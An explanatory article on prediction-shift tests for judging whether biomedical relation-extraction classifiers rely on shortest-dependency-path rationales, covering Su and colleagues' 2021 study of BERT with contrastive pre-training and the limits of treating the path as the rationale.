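# Prediction-shift tests: judging whether a text classifier relies on its rationale by editing the other words

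## Rationales, and what it means for one to be faithful

A prediction-shift test checks which words of a text a classifier depends on. The tester picks out the words that supposedly justify the classifier's label, keeps them fixed, replaces some of the other words with synonyms, and sees whether the label changes. Such a change is a prediction shift, and the prediction-shift count is the number of test examples on which one occurs. Su, Peng and Vijay-Shanker (2021) introduced the count under this name in *Improving BERT Model Using Contrastive Learning for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, where they applied it to programs that find statements about proteins, drugs and chemicals in biomedical articles. They read a low count as evidence that the classifier bases its labels on the fixed words.

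A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. A neural classifier usually computes a probability for each label. These class probabilities add up to 1, and the label with the highest one is the predicted label. The probabilities can change considerably without changing the predicted label. For example, a classifier that gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for one wording of a review and 0.60 for another predicts "positive" both times.

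Relation extraction is text classification applied to a pair of entities. The input is a sentence in which two entities carry a mark, and the label names the relation, if any, that the sentence states between them. One example from Su and colleagues reads:

> We further show that @PROTEIN$ directly interacts with @PROTEIN$ and Rpn4.

The tag @PROTEIN$ replaces the names of the two proteins in question, so that the classifier can locate the pair. Rpn4, a third protein, keeps its name because it is outside the pair. A sentence with three proteins contains three pairs, so it can supply three examples.

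For protein pairs, the classifier chooses between two labels, interaction or none. Drug pairs have four kinds of relation and chemical–protein pairs have five. Both also have a negative class, for pairs with no relation stated in the sentence. This label depends only on the sentence, so two proteins that are merely mentioned together may well interact in a cell.

Grammar gives one way to narrow down which words state the relation. A dependency parse links each word to the word on which it grammatically depends, for instance a subject to its verb or an adjective to its noun. Bunescu and Mooney (2005), in *A Shortest Path Dependency Kernel for Relation Extraction*, use a newspaper sentence about protesters who seized several pumping stations. "Protesters" and "stations" both attach to "seized", while "several" and "pumping" attach to "stations". If one draws the words as points and the links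 as arrows, there is a route from any word to any other. The shortest route between two entities, ignoring which way the arrows point, is the shortest dependency path:

> protesters → seized ← stations

"Several" and "pumping" are not on the path. A path can also run through more than one verb. The protesters in the same sentence were holding workers hostage, and the path from "workers" to "stations" goes through "holding", "protesters" and "seized".

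Bunescu and Mooney proposed, as a hypothesis about sentences, that almost everything the parse contributes to establishing a relation lies on this path. Their classifier took the path as its input, with some grammatical categories added, so the rest of the sentence could have little effect on its labels. But the classifiers in the 2021 test are versions of BERT, a language model that processes the whole sentence, so any word in it could in principle affect the label.

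In the protein sentence, Su and colleagues give the path as the first protein, "interacts" and the second protein. The other eight of the eleven words, including "directly" and "Rpn4", are off-path words. Which words are on the path depends on the conventions of the parse. Bunescu and Mooney's paths can include prepositions, so by their convention "with" would be on the path too.

### Who or what picks the rationale

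A rationale is a subset of the input words that supposedly justifies a classifier's label. Definitions vary a little. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that justify their output, describes rationales as snippets that support outputs. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) requires a rationale to be short, so that it makes clear what is most important, and sufficient for a correct prediction without the rest of the text. Su and colleagues likewise define it as the evidence in the input for making *correct* predictions. But a classifier also relies on some of the words when it returns the wrong label, and those are often the words a user most wants to know about.

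People can mark rationales, as human annotators did for every dataset in ERASER. In one dataset of sentence pairs, an annotator who judged a pair contradictory had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. For reports of medical trials, DeYoung and colleagues had doctors mark the rationales.

A rule can pick out the rationale without annotators. The 2021 test treats the words on the shortest dependency path as the rationale, in every sentence and for every classifier. Su and colleagues adopt this rule as a hypothesis, citing Bunescu and Mooney.

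The remaining possibility is to extract the rationale from a model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) does this with two neural networks trained together. The generator selects words from the text, and the encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. The training data doesn't mark the correct rationales. Training penalises prediction errors and selections that are long or scattered, so the generator learns to pick short phrases that are enough for the encoder to make the prediction. From a beer review with five stars for appearance, such a system should pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

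Other methods work on an existing classifier. A feature attribution method scores every word by how much it contributed to the prediction, and the rationale is the few highest-scoring words, as Zhao and Aletras (2023) describe in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. Some of these methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Others fit a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour.

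A rationale from an annotator or a grammatical rule does not depend on the classifier. "Interacts" is on the path in the protein sentence even if a classifier bases its label entirely on "Rpn4". Testing a path-based rationale therefore means checking a guess from linguistics against what a particular classifier does. Only an extracted rationale is derived from the model's own behaviour, and it may still be wrong. Zhao and Aletras point to earlier findings that different attribution methods give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input, and these cannot all be right.

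### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either quality without the other. For example, if developers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote, its explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing in this training makes them reflect how the classifier reaches its outputs.

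Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation can do more harm when it is more convincing.

Because of this distinction, evaluators should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality to measure faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Evaluators should not use human-provided correct labels either, because these reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do, and a good method has to explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones.

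Explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the classifier reached its labels.

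By this standard, some familiar evidence for rationales shows only that they are plausible. Lei and colleagues compared their extracted words with human annotations of the beer reviews, and about 96 per cent of the words selected for appearance came from sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance. This is a good result for agreement with people. DeYoung and colleagues note more generally that a match with human rationales does not establish that the model relied on those words.

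Researchers disagree about whether a model's design can guarantee that its rationales are faithful. DeYoung and colleagues regard generator-and-encoder systems as faithful by construction, since the encoder, which makes the prediction, receives only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any such "inherent" interpretability as a claim that still needs checking. The design guarantees that unselected words never reach the encoder, but it doesn't show which of the selected words the encoder used or how the generator used the full text to choose them.

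Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so it loses information and will fail to match the model on some inputs. A critic can therefore expect to find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is good enough for the intended use. A method might be adequate for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but inadequate for question answering.

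*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still organises the evaluation of explanations around plausibility and faithfulness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, and treats agreement with human highlights as a stand-in for plausibility. Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict in practice. When Sun compared several kinds of highlighting, explanations made of paired phrases did best on most measures, but with a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one common measure of faithfulness.

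### Editing the input and watching the output

Faithfulness is hard to measure because, as Zhao and Aletras note, nobody has access to the true rationale behind a model's prediction. A person can inspect every number inside a neural network and still not know which words the label depends on.

Attention weights, the numbers inside many language models that determine how strongly the model draws on each position in the text, illustrate the difficulty. DeYoung and colleagues cite a series of studies in which these weights, once seen as a ready-made explanation, were not faithful in general. They suggest this is because the network mixes information between positions. By the later layers, the numbers the network holds at the position of "interacts" also contain information from "directly", "Rpn4" and the other words, so a large weight on that position does not mean that the model relied on the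 word "interacts" itself.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, most of which involve changing the input. Jacovi and Goldberg treat highlighting as a claim that some words matter more to the model's decision than others, which can be tested by erasing words. The decision should change when the tester erases the most relevant words and stay the same when the tester erases the least relevant ones. The tester can measure the change in the original label's probability or check whether the label itself changes. Established measures of this type include sufficiency, which is how well the rationale alone preserves the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which measures how necessary the rationale is by how much the prediction changes without it.

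Such tests need assumptions to connect output with reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three in the literature, without endorsing them. The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The "prediction assumption" is that one model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. A prediction-shift test compares one model's labels on two similar sentences, so it relies on something close to the prediction assumption. It also divides the sentence into words that should matter and words that should not, much as the linearity assumption does.

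Erasing words may leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, and Zhao and Aletras warn that the model's behaviour on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles whole sentences. The prediction-shift test instead uses meaning-preserving edits, which are changes of wording meant to keep the correct label the same. In the protein sentence, for instance, "directly" becomes "straight", and the path through "interacts" stays as it is.

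Su and colleagues call a rationale completely faithful if the model makes all its predictions from that part of the input, and more faithful the more it influences them. Their inference from edited sentences to faithfulness comes down to this:

1. The words on the shortest dependency path contain all the information that the sentence needs to state the relation.
2. Replacing off-path words with synonyms leaves that relation, and so the correct label, unchanged.
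3. If the classifier gives the edited sentence the same label as the original, it relied on the words on the path; if the label changes, off-path words influenced it.

The fewer labels change across a set of test sentences, the more the classifier relies on the shortest dependency path, and the more faithful that path is as a rationale.

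## How the label changes are counted, and what the 2021 study found

The 2021 paper is mainly about a training method, contrastive pre-training, which Su and colleagues developed to make BERT models better at relation extraction. They used the prediction-shift test to compare models with and without this training. For each example in the test set, the test has six steps:

1. Replace the names of the two entities with tags.
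2. Parse the sentence and find the shortest dependency path between the tags.
3. Keep the path as it is and pick some of the off-path words at random.
4. Replace each of these words with a synonym, chosen at random from those listed in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
5. Run the classifier on the original sentence and on the edited one.
6. If the example is "nonnegative" and the two predicted labels differ, add one to the count.

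The number of words to replace is $n = 0.1 \times l$, where $l$ is the length of the sentence. For the eleven-word protein sentence, $n$ is 1.1, which fits the single change from "directly" to "straight". Most sentences in the test are longer. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Peng, Yan and Lu, 2019) gives average lengths of 34.3 for the chemical–protein sentences and 41.7 for the drug sentences, which means three or four replacements in a sentence of average length.

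Su and colleagues do not name the parser or explain what happens when a word has no synonym. This must come up often, because WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the protein sentence, it has no synonyms for "that", "and" or "Rpn4", so the realistic candidates are "further", "show" and "directly".

As a formula, the prediction-shift count is

$$C = \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

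Here $x_i$ is an original sentence, $x_i'$ is its edited copy, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the classifier predicts. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, and $T$ is the set of nonnegative test examples. Each sentence has one edited copy, so a different random choice of synonyms could give a different count.

The count doesn't depend on whether either label is correct. If a classifier labels the original sentence wrongly and the edited one correctly, that adds one to the count, and so does the reverse. Changes in probability that don't change the label aren't counted.

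### Which examples are "nonnegative"?

Su and colleagues do not make clear which examples belong to $T$. They define a shift as a case in which "the model predicts one test example (nonnegative)" with one label and its edited copy with another. "Nonnegative" could describe the example, meaning that the sentence states a relation, or the prediction, meaning that the classifier finds a relation in the original sentence.

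The two readings differ when the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose a sentence states an interaction, and the classifier misses it in the original but detects it in the edited copy. This counts as a shift only if "nonnegative" refers to the true label. If a sentence states no interaction, and the classifier wrongly predicts one until a word is replaced with a synonym, the change counts as a shift only if "nonnegative" refers to the predicted label. The two published examples fit either reading, because Su and colleagues show the predicted label changing from a relation to the negative class in both.

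On either reading, the count omits errors in which the classifier correctly finds no relation in a sentence, then reports one after an off-path word is replaced with a synonym. Such an error would clearly show that an off-path word can make the classifier report a relation the sentence does not state.

### The three corpora

Su and colleagues ran the test on three collections of sentences in which experts had marked the relations. ChemProt covers chemicals and proteins in article abstracts, with separate classes for, say, chemicals that activate a protein and chemicals that inhibit it. DDI covers pairs of drugs in 792 texts from the drug database DrugBank and 233 article abstracts. Its classes include "mechanism" (for example, one drug slows the elimination of another) and "effect" (for example, one drug increases sensitivity to another).

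AIMed covers pairs of proteins. Su and Vijay-Shanker (2020), in *Investigation of BERT Model on Biomedical Relation Extraction*, describe it as 750 abstracts with 1,000 interacting and 4,834 non-interacting pairs. Peng and Lu (2017), in *Deep learning for extracting protein-protein interactions from biomedical literature*, report the same numbers of pairs in 1,955 sentences.

Unlike ChemProt and DDI, AIMed has no standard test set, so Su and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the examples into ten parts and trained ten classifiers, testing each on a different part and training it on the other nine. Every example is therefore tested once, and the AIMed count is the sum over all ten classifiers.

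| Corpus | Pairs | Test examples | Examples that state a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | chemical–protein | 15,745 | 3,458 (22%) |
| DDI | drug–drug | 5,716 | 979 (17%) |
| AIMed | protein–protein | 5,834 | 1,000 (17%) |

For ChemProt and DDI, the totals come from Su and colleagues and the numbers in the last column from Peng and colleagues. Combining them assumes that both papers used the same test examples, which is likely but not certain.

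If the restriction to nonnegative examples refers to the true label, the count leaves out 78 per cent of the test examples in ChemProt and 83 per cent in the other two corpora, according to the table.

### Contrastive pre-training

The models in the study start from BioBERT and PubMedBERT, two versions of BERT for biomedical text. BioBERT is the general-purpose BERT trained further on biomedical articles, while PubMedBERT was trained from scratch on article abstracts. Normally the next step is fine-tuning, in which the model learns the relation labels from annotated examples. Su and colleagues added contrastive pre-training before fine-tuning.

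The idea comes from computer vision. Rotating a photograph does not change what is in it, so a model can learn to represent the original and the rotated version similarly, and other photographs differently. Text is harder to edit this way because changing one word can change what a sentence states. To deal with this, Su and colleagues made the same edits as in the prediction-shift test.

Training works on a batch of $N$ sentences at a time. A program makes two edited copies of each sentence, with different words replaced, so the batch contains $2N$ copies. BERT turns each copy into a vector, or list of numbers, $h$. A small additional network, the projection head, then turns $h$ into another vector, $z$:

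$$z = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of numbers that the network learns, and $\phi$ replaces negative values with zero. If $z'$ and $z''$ come from two copies of the same sentence, their loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\ell(z', z'') = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z', z'')/\tau)}{\sum_{z_k \neq z'} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z', z_k)/\tau)}$$

The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The sum runs over the other copy of the same sentence and the $2(N-1)$ copies of other sentences. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1 in the study, and such a small value magnifies differences in similarity.

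For example, suppose a batch has only two sentences. If the two copies of the first have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the copies of the second, the loss for the first pair is about 0.04. If the two copies are only as similar to each other as to the copies of the second sentence, the loss rises to about 1.1. Training therefore makes copies of the same sentence more similar and copies of different sentences less similar. The real batches held 256 sentences for BioBERT and 128 for PubMedBERT, so each copy was compared with 510 or 254 copies of other sentences.

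The loss does not use relation labels, so it pushes apart two sentences in the same batch even if they state the same relation in different words. The model learns about relations only during fine-tuning, for which Su and colleagues discarded the projection head and kept BERT.

They first tried contrastive pre-training on the annotated training sentences. This improved accuracy only slightly, and they thought the small size of the training sets might be the reason. They then collected more sentences using three databases of known interactions: IntAct for proteins, DrugBank for drugs, and BioGRID for chemicals and proteins. Each pair of entities in a sentence became a separate example, so a sentence about the proteins NIPP1, PP1 and Sap155 produced three examples. Nobody had to annotate these sentences because the loss doesn't use labels.

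The extra data came to 97,853 examples for proteins, 67,959 for drugs and 35,500 for chemicals and proteins, compared with 5,251 (in each fold), 22,233 and 18,035 in the annotated training sets. Most of the DDI corpus also comes from DrugBank, so some of its test sentences could be among the extra drug sentences. The paper does not mention a check for this.

### Why synonyms?

Su and colleagues also considered two other edits, swapping the positions of two words and deleting words at random. To choose among the three, they added edited sentences of each kind to the annotated training data, fine-tuned BioBERT on the mixture, and compared F1 scores.

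The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the classifier's reported relations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true relations that it finds. For ChemProt and DDI, the score covers the relation classes and leaves out the negative class.

| Training data | ChemProt | DDI | AIMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 75.3 | 79.0 | 81.0 |
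| With swapped words | 75.6 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| With deleted words | 75.4 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| With synonyms | 76.0 | 80.1 | 81.9 |

Synonyms gave the best score on all three corpora, so Su and colleagues used them for contrastive pre-training and later for the prediction-shift test. Swapping words lowered the AIMed score by 5.6 points, and they suggest that swapping may change the relation a sentence expresses. The experiment shows that sentences with synonyms are useful training data on average. This is only indirect evidence that synonyms preserve a sentence's meaning, because it could be true even if some of the replacements changed the meaning.

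In the table, adding sentences with synonyms to the fine-tuning data gave BioBERT slightly higher F1 scores than contrastive pre-training on the annotated sentences, which reached 75.8, 79.9 and 81.3. Contrastive pre-training scored higher only with the extra data from the databases.

### The counts

Su and colleagues report prediction-shift counts on each corpus for BioBERT and PubMedBERT, each fine-tuned with and without contrastive pre-training on the extra data. In each pair of numbers in the table below, the first is for the model without contrastive pre-training and the second is for the model with it. The rates are the counts divided by the number of test examples that state a relation.

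| Corpus | Model | F1 score | Prediction shifts | Fall in count | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | BioBERT | 75.3 → 76.3 | 246 → 191 | 22% | 7.1% → 5.5% |
| ChemProt | PubMedBERT | 77.3 → 78.7 | 248 → 189 | 24% | 7.2% → 5.5% |
| DDI | BioBERT | 79.0 → 80.6 | 111 → 89 | 20% | 11.3% → 9.1% |
| DDI | PubMedBERT | 82.3 → 82.9 | 90 → 75 | 17% | 9.2% → 7.7% |
| AIMed | BioBERT | 81.0 → 82.1 | 51 → 33 | 35% | 5.1% → 3.3% |
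| AIMed | PubMedBERT | 82.1 → 82.7 | 49 → 34 | 31% | 4.9% → 3.4% |

With contrastive pre-training, the count fell and F1 rose in all six comparisons. Su and colleagues describe the fall in the counts as dramatic, and in relative terms it is between a sixth and a third. The change in the rates is more modest. About nine in ten labels or more stayed the same after the edits even without contrastive pre-training, and roughly two more in every hundred did with it. The AIMed counts are totals for ten classifiers, so the number per classifier is especially small. On average, each BioBERT classifier had about five shifts without contrastive pre-training and three with it.

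The raw counts cannot be compared across corpora because the corpora differ in size. ChemProt has the highest counts, but DDI has the highest rates. DDI's rates may be higher partly because its sentences are longer, so the procedure replaces more words in each.

These rates assume that "nonnegative" refers to the true label. If it refers to the predicted label, the right denominator is the number of relations the classifier reports, which can be estimated as the number of true relations times recall divided by precision. For BioBERT on ChemProt, with a recall of 76.3 and a precision of 74.3, this gives about 3,550 instead of 3,458, and the rate becomes 6.9 per cent instead of 7.1. None of the twelve rates changes by more than about half a percentage point, so the size of the effect is similar under either reading.

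The prediction-shift count and the F1 score seem to measure different things. Without contrastive pre-training, PubMedBERT was two points more accurate than BioBERT on ChemProt, but the two had almost the same count (248 and 246). On DDI, switching from BioBERT to PubMedBERT lowered the count by 21, about as much as adding contrastive pre-training to BioBERT did (22).

It is harder to tell which part of the training caused the fall. The models with lower counts had undergone contrastive pre-training, but they had also been trained on tens of thousands of extra biomedical sentences. Su and colleagues report no counts for contrastive pre-training on the annotated sentences alone, or for models fine-tuned on sentences with synonyms. They also did not train a model on the extra sentences with BERT's ordinary objectives, which would have shown how much the extra text contributes by itself.

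The contrastive loss is still a plausible cause. The classifier computes its label from the vector $h$, and contrastive pre-training makes this vector similar for sentences that differ only in off-path synonyms. If the similarity remains after fine-tuning, two such sentences will usually get the same label. The test uses the same kind of edit as the training, so a lower count of label changes is less surprising.

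### Two readings of the result, and its uptake

Su and colleagues conclude from the lower counts that models with contrastive pre-training depend more on the shortest dependency path, so "the rationales are more faithful". They add that these models withstand small changes to the input, "which means the models are more robust".

A classifier that changes its label less often when synonyms replace some of the words is, by definition, more robust to that kind of replacement. The conclusion about faithfulness also depends on the three premises about the path, the synonyms and unchanged labels. Su and colleagues nevertheless state the conclusion about faithfulness in the paper's abstract, writing that BERT with contrastive pre-training "relies more on rationales for prediction".

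Su's dissertation at the University of Delaware, *Enhancing model generalization for relation extraction in biomedical domain*, repeats this claim in the same words. It presents contrastive learning as one of four ways to help relation-extraction models generalise from small training sets.

Outside readers could also take the count as a measure of robustness alone. Srivastava, Bej and colleagues (2021) reviewed the paper a few months after it appeared, in *Self-Attention-Based Models for the Extraction of Molecular Interactions from Biological Texts*. They describe prediction shift as a measure of how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input, without mentioning rationales or faithfulness, and use the result to argue that the new model is more robust.

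Srivastava and colleagues did not consider the gain in accuracy a significant improvement on the models of Su and Vijay-Shanker from the year before. However, the numbers they give as F1 scores for DDI and ChemProt, 82.4 and 76.9, are recall. The F1 scores were 82.9 and 78.7, compared with 80.7 and 76.8 for the best of the earlier models. Much of this improvement comes from PubMedBERT itself, which scored 82.3 and 77.3 without contrastive pre-training.

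In research on attacks against recommender systems, "prediction shift" instead means the change in an item's predicted rating after an attacker adds fake user profiles. Su and colleagues released their code and the edited test sets, but no later paper appears to have used the count as a test of rationales under this name, so the evidence for it is still these twelve counts, all from the group that proposed it.

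## Does the rationale contain every word that matters?

In the 2021 study's prediction-shift test, Su and colleagues keep the shortest dependency path fixed because they assume it contains all the information the sentence gives about the relation. They took the idea from Bunescu and Mooney, who claimed only that the path "typically" captures the information needed to assert a relation. Researchers have since found many exceptions.

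### The case for the path

Bunescu and Mooney based their hypothesis on sentence structure. A verb such as "seized" is a predicate, and the nouns naming who seized and what was seized are its arguments. If both entities are arguments of one predicate, the path between them passes through that predicate. If they belong to different predicates with an argument in common, the path passes through the shared argument, as when "protesters" connects the workers being held to the stations being seized. A reader can see from the path who did what to whom. Someone who seizes a station is presumably at the station, so the path is enough to infer a location.

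They tested the idea on newspaper articles from the ACE corpus, using 422 documents for training and 97 for testing. The documents contain 7,646 relations within single sentences, in five broad classes such as a person's role in an organisation. Their classifier scored an F1 of 50.5, against 38.0 for an earlier program by Culotta and Sorensen that used the smallest part of the parse containing both entities. When both programs detected relations first and then classified them, the scores rose to 52.5 and 45.8.

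The path was a better input than a larger piece of the parse for a classifier trained on about 6,000 relations. Irrelevant words can lead such a classifier to learn accidental patterns, so a short input may be best even if it leaves out something useful. The better version still found only 44 per cent of the relations. Missing words may not be the main reason it missed the rest, because the classifier also treated any two paths of different lengths as completely dissimilar.

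Bunescu and Mooney also made an exception to their rule. In "He never went to Paris", the word "never" is off the path from "He" to "Paris", so they marked "went" as negative. In the 2021 test, "never" would be handled like any other off-path word.

### Sentences that need more than the path

Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018), in *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction*, give two examples in which the dependency path is not enough to identify the relation. In one, a sentence says of a man that "he was not a relative of Mike Cane". The path runs from "he" through "relative" to "Mike Cane", which suggests a family relation, but the correct label is no relation because of the word "not", which is off the path.

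Their other example is "She was diagnosed with cancer last year, and succumbed this June". The path contains only "She", "diagnosed" and "cancer". Those words show that she had cancer, but a reader needs "succumbed" to know that she died of it.

Zhang and colleagues proposed path-centric pruning to recover such words. This method keeps the path and every word up to $K$ grammatical links away from it, within the smallest branch (subtree) of the parse that contains both entities. With $K=0$, it keeps only the path. With $K=1$, it also keeps the words attached directly to the path, including "not" and "succumbed". With $K=\infty$, it keeps the whole subtree.

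They compared these settings on TACRED, a collection of over 106,000 entity pairs with 41 relations and a "no relation" class. All three neural networks they tried had their highest F1 score at $K=1$. Scores were lower with the path alone, the whole subtree, or the parse of the entire sentence. Including words next to the path therefore helped, but adding more distant words lowered the scores overall.

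In *Attention Guided Graph Convolutional Networks for Relation Extraction*, Guo, Zhang and Lu (2019) repeated the comparison on TACRED with their own network. They also ran one of the earlier networks on biomedical texts about drugs, genes and mutations. The table gives F1 scores for TACRED and accuracy for the biomedical tasks.

| Words kept | TACRED | Drug–gene–mutation: related or not | Drug–gene–mutation: which relation | Drug–mutation: related or not | Drug–mutation: which relation |
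|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only ($K=0$) | 67.0 | 85.8 | 75.6 | 82.7 | 72.3 |
| One link away ($K=1$) | 67.9 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 83.4 | 73.6 |
| Two links away ($K=2$) | 67.5 | 85.0 | 77.9 | 83.7 | 73.1 |
| Full parse | 68.2 | 84.8 | 77.5 | 83.6 | 74.3 |

The path alone gives the lowest score in four of the five columns, but never by more than 2.5 points. This supports the word "typically", since most but not all of the useful information is on the path. The TACRED gap probably understates how much useful information is off the path. Before pruning, the network passes the whole sentence through a layer that mixes information between neighbouring words, so even the path-only version may have information about an off-path "not". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why their own network with such a layer was less sensitive to pruning.

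The path alone was the best input for deciding whether a drug, a gene and a mutation were related, but the worst for deciding how they were related. Words off the path may therefore matter more when a classifier has to name the kind of relation, as it does for the chemical–protein and drug–drug pairs in the 2021 study.

Even $K=1$ can be too narrow. In a passage about tumours with a certain mutation, the words "partial response" describe the effect of the drug gefitinib, but they are more than one link from the path, so $K=1$ leaves them out. The correct label is "sensitivity", but the earlier network predicted "response" with both $K=0$ and $K=1$. Guo and colleagues suspect the missing words caused the error.

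### Lists of proteins and faulty parses

Biomedical sentences often join proteins with "and". Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2010) point out in *Walk-weighted subsequence kernels for protein-protein interaction extraction* that many parses link two such proteins directly. In "interaction between A and B", the path then goes straight from A to B and leaves out "interaction". A sentence that merely lists A and B as proteins under study would produce the same path.

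Kim and colleagues therefore extended these paths to include nearby words such as "interaction" or "association", and added a mark for negation. Their program still made mistakes when the decisive words were further away. It missed interactions because the extended path left out "binding", and it reported a false one because the path left out "is not necessary". In another sentence, the path contained "interacts with", but the sentence began "we investigated whether", so it did not state that the interaction occurs.

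The sentence collections in their study include AIMed, the source of the protein pairs in the 2021 test. If Su and colleagues' parser links coordinated proteins directly, the rationale for some of these pairs contains only the two protein tags, and the test can replace every word that states the interaction.

Airola, Pyysalo and colleagues (2008), in *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction*, had already objected that the shortest path excludes relevant words "even in many simple cases". They kept the whole parse, giving links on the path a weight of 0.9 and all others 0.3. On AIMed this gave an F1 score of 56.4, almost the same as the 56.6 that Kim and colleagues later reached with extended paths. On BioInfer, a larger collection of protein sentences, the whole parse did better, with 61.3 against 57.6. An extended path can thus compete with the whole parse, but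 the 2021 test uses the path without extensions.

A different parsing convention can solve part of the problem. Pyysalo, Ohta and Tsujii (2011), in *An analysis of gene/protein associations at PubMed scale*, excluded the links between coordinated words to force paths through a word like "interaction" instead. Su and colleagues do not say which convention they used.

Parsers also make mistakes, especially in long sentences with lists and abbreviations. Kim and colleagues trained and tested their program twice on one small collection, and its F1 score was 82.1 with parses that people had corrected and 68.5 with automatic ones. The two sets of parses also used different categories of grammatical links, so parsing errors may not explain the whole drop. In a prediction-shift test, a faulty parse leads the tester to protect the wrong words.

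### What a wrong rationale does to the count

Suppose two classifiers correctly label cancer as the cause of death in the sentence about the woman with cancer. One relies on "succumbed", as a person would. The other has learned to give this label whenever "diagnosed" and "cancer" occur together. The tester replaces "succumbed" with "yielded", which WordNet lists as a synonym. The first classifier may change its label, which adds one to its count. The second will keep its label, although it would give the same label if the patient had been diagnosed with cancer and recovered.

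The count correctly shows that the second classifier relies more on the path. But Su and colleagues define a rationale as the evidence for making correct predictions, and in this sentence the path is not enough evidence. A tester who treats the path as the rationale will judge the first classifier to be less faithful, even though it handles the sentence better.

Negation has a less visible effect, because the count covers only "nonnegative" examples. If this means sentences that state a relation, the sentence about Mike Cane is excluded. If it means sentences in which the classifier finds a relation, the Mike Cane sentence is counted only when the classifier gets it wrong. A classifier that makes this error may be ignoring "not", and then replacing off-path words will probably not change its label. It therefore appears to rely on the rationale, and in a sense it does, but that reliance causes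 the error.

Even rare exceptions could affect the results, because only about 3 to 11 per cent of the sentences that state a relation had a prediction shift in the 2021 study. If the path omits a necessary word in even a few per cent of sentences, a good part of those shifts could come from classifiers that read the omitted words properly. Su and colleagues do not report how often the path omits a necessary word in their three corpora.

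A rationale that includes too many words causes the opposite error. The tester never edits the words inside it, so a classifier can rely on an irrelevant word there without affecting the count. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their networks associated the name "Buffett" with owning shares because the two often occurred together in the data. If the rationale includes the name, a prediction-shift test cannot reveal this shortcut.

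The names of the two entities are always on the path, because they are its endpoints, so a classifier that looked only at the names would never have a prediction shift. This could have been a serious weakness, because a classifier can learn a lot from the entities alone. On SemEval, another collection of relations, Zhang and colleagues reduced every sentence to its two entities joined by "and". A classifier trained on these fragments still had an F1 score of 65.1, compared with 83.6 for one trained on full sentences. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the names with tags, though the tags remain fixed.

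If the rationale is the entire text, the tester has nothing to edit, so the count is zero for every classifier. A low count therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much of the text the rationale covers.

Between the extremes, the effect of size is less simple. The 2021 test replaces a tenth of the words, however long the path is. If $r$ of a sentence's $l$ words are in the rationale and every other word has a synonym, each word outside the rationale has this chance of replacement:

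$$p = \frac{0.1 \times l}{l-r}$$

In a 40-word sentence with a four-word rationale, $p$ is 4/36, or 11 per cent. With a 20-word rationale it is 4/20, or 20 per cent. The wider rationale protects more words from editing, but each remaining word is edited more often, so the count could go up or down. This makes counts from rationales of different sizes hard to compare.

A useful control would be to repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen words held fixed instead of the rationale. If the count is about the same, fixing the rationale in particular makes little difference. Su and colleagues do not report such a control.

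### Would another rationale be better?

A tester could use words that people have marked, but people disagree about which words to mark. In *HateXplain*, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, several annotators marked each post. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, made one set of rationales from the words that any annotator had marked and another from the words that all had marked. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead includes a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it. Each choice would leave different words open to editing in a prediction-shift test. Rationale size also varies between tasks. Across the six datasets that Kamp and colleagues used, the average share of the text in the rationale ranged from 1 to 46 per cent.

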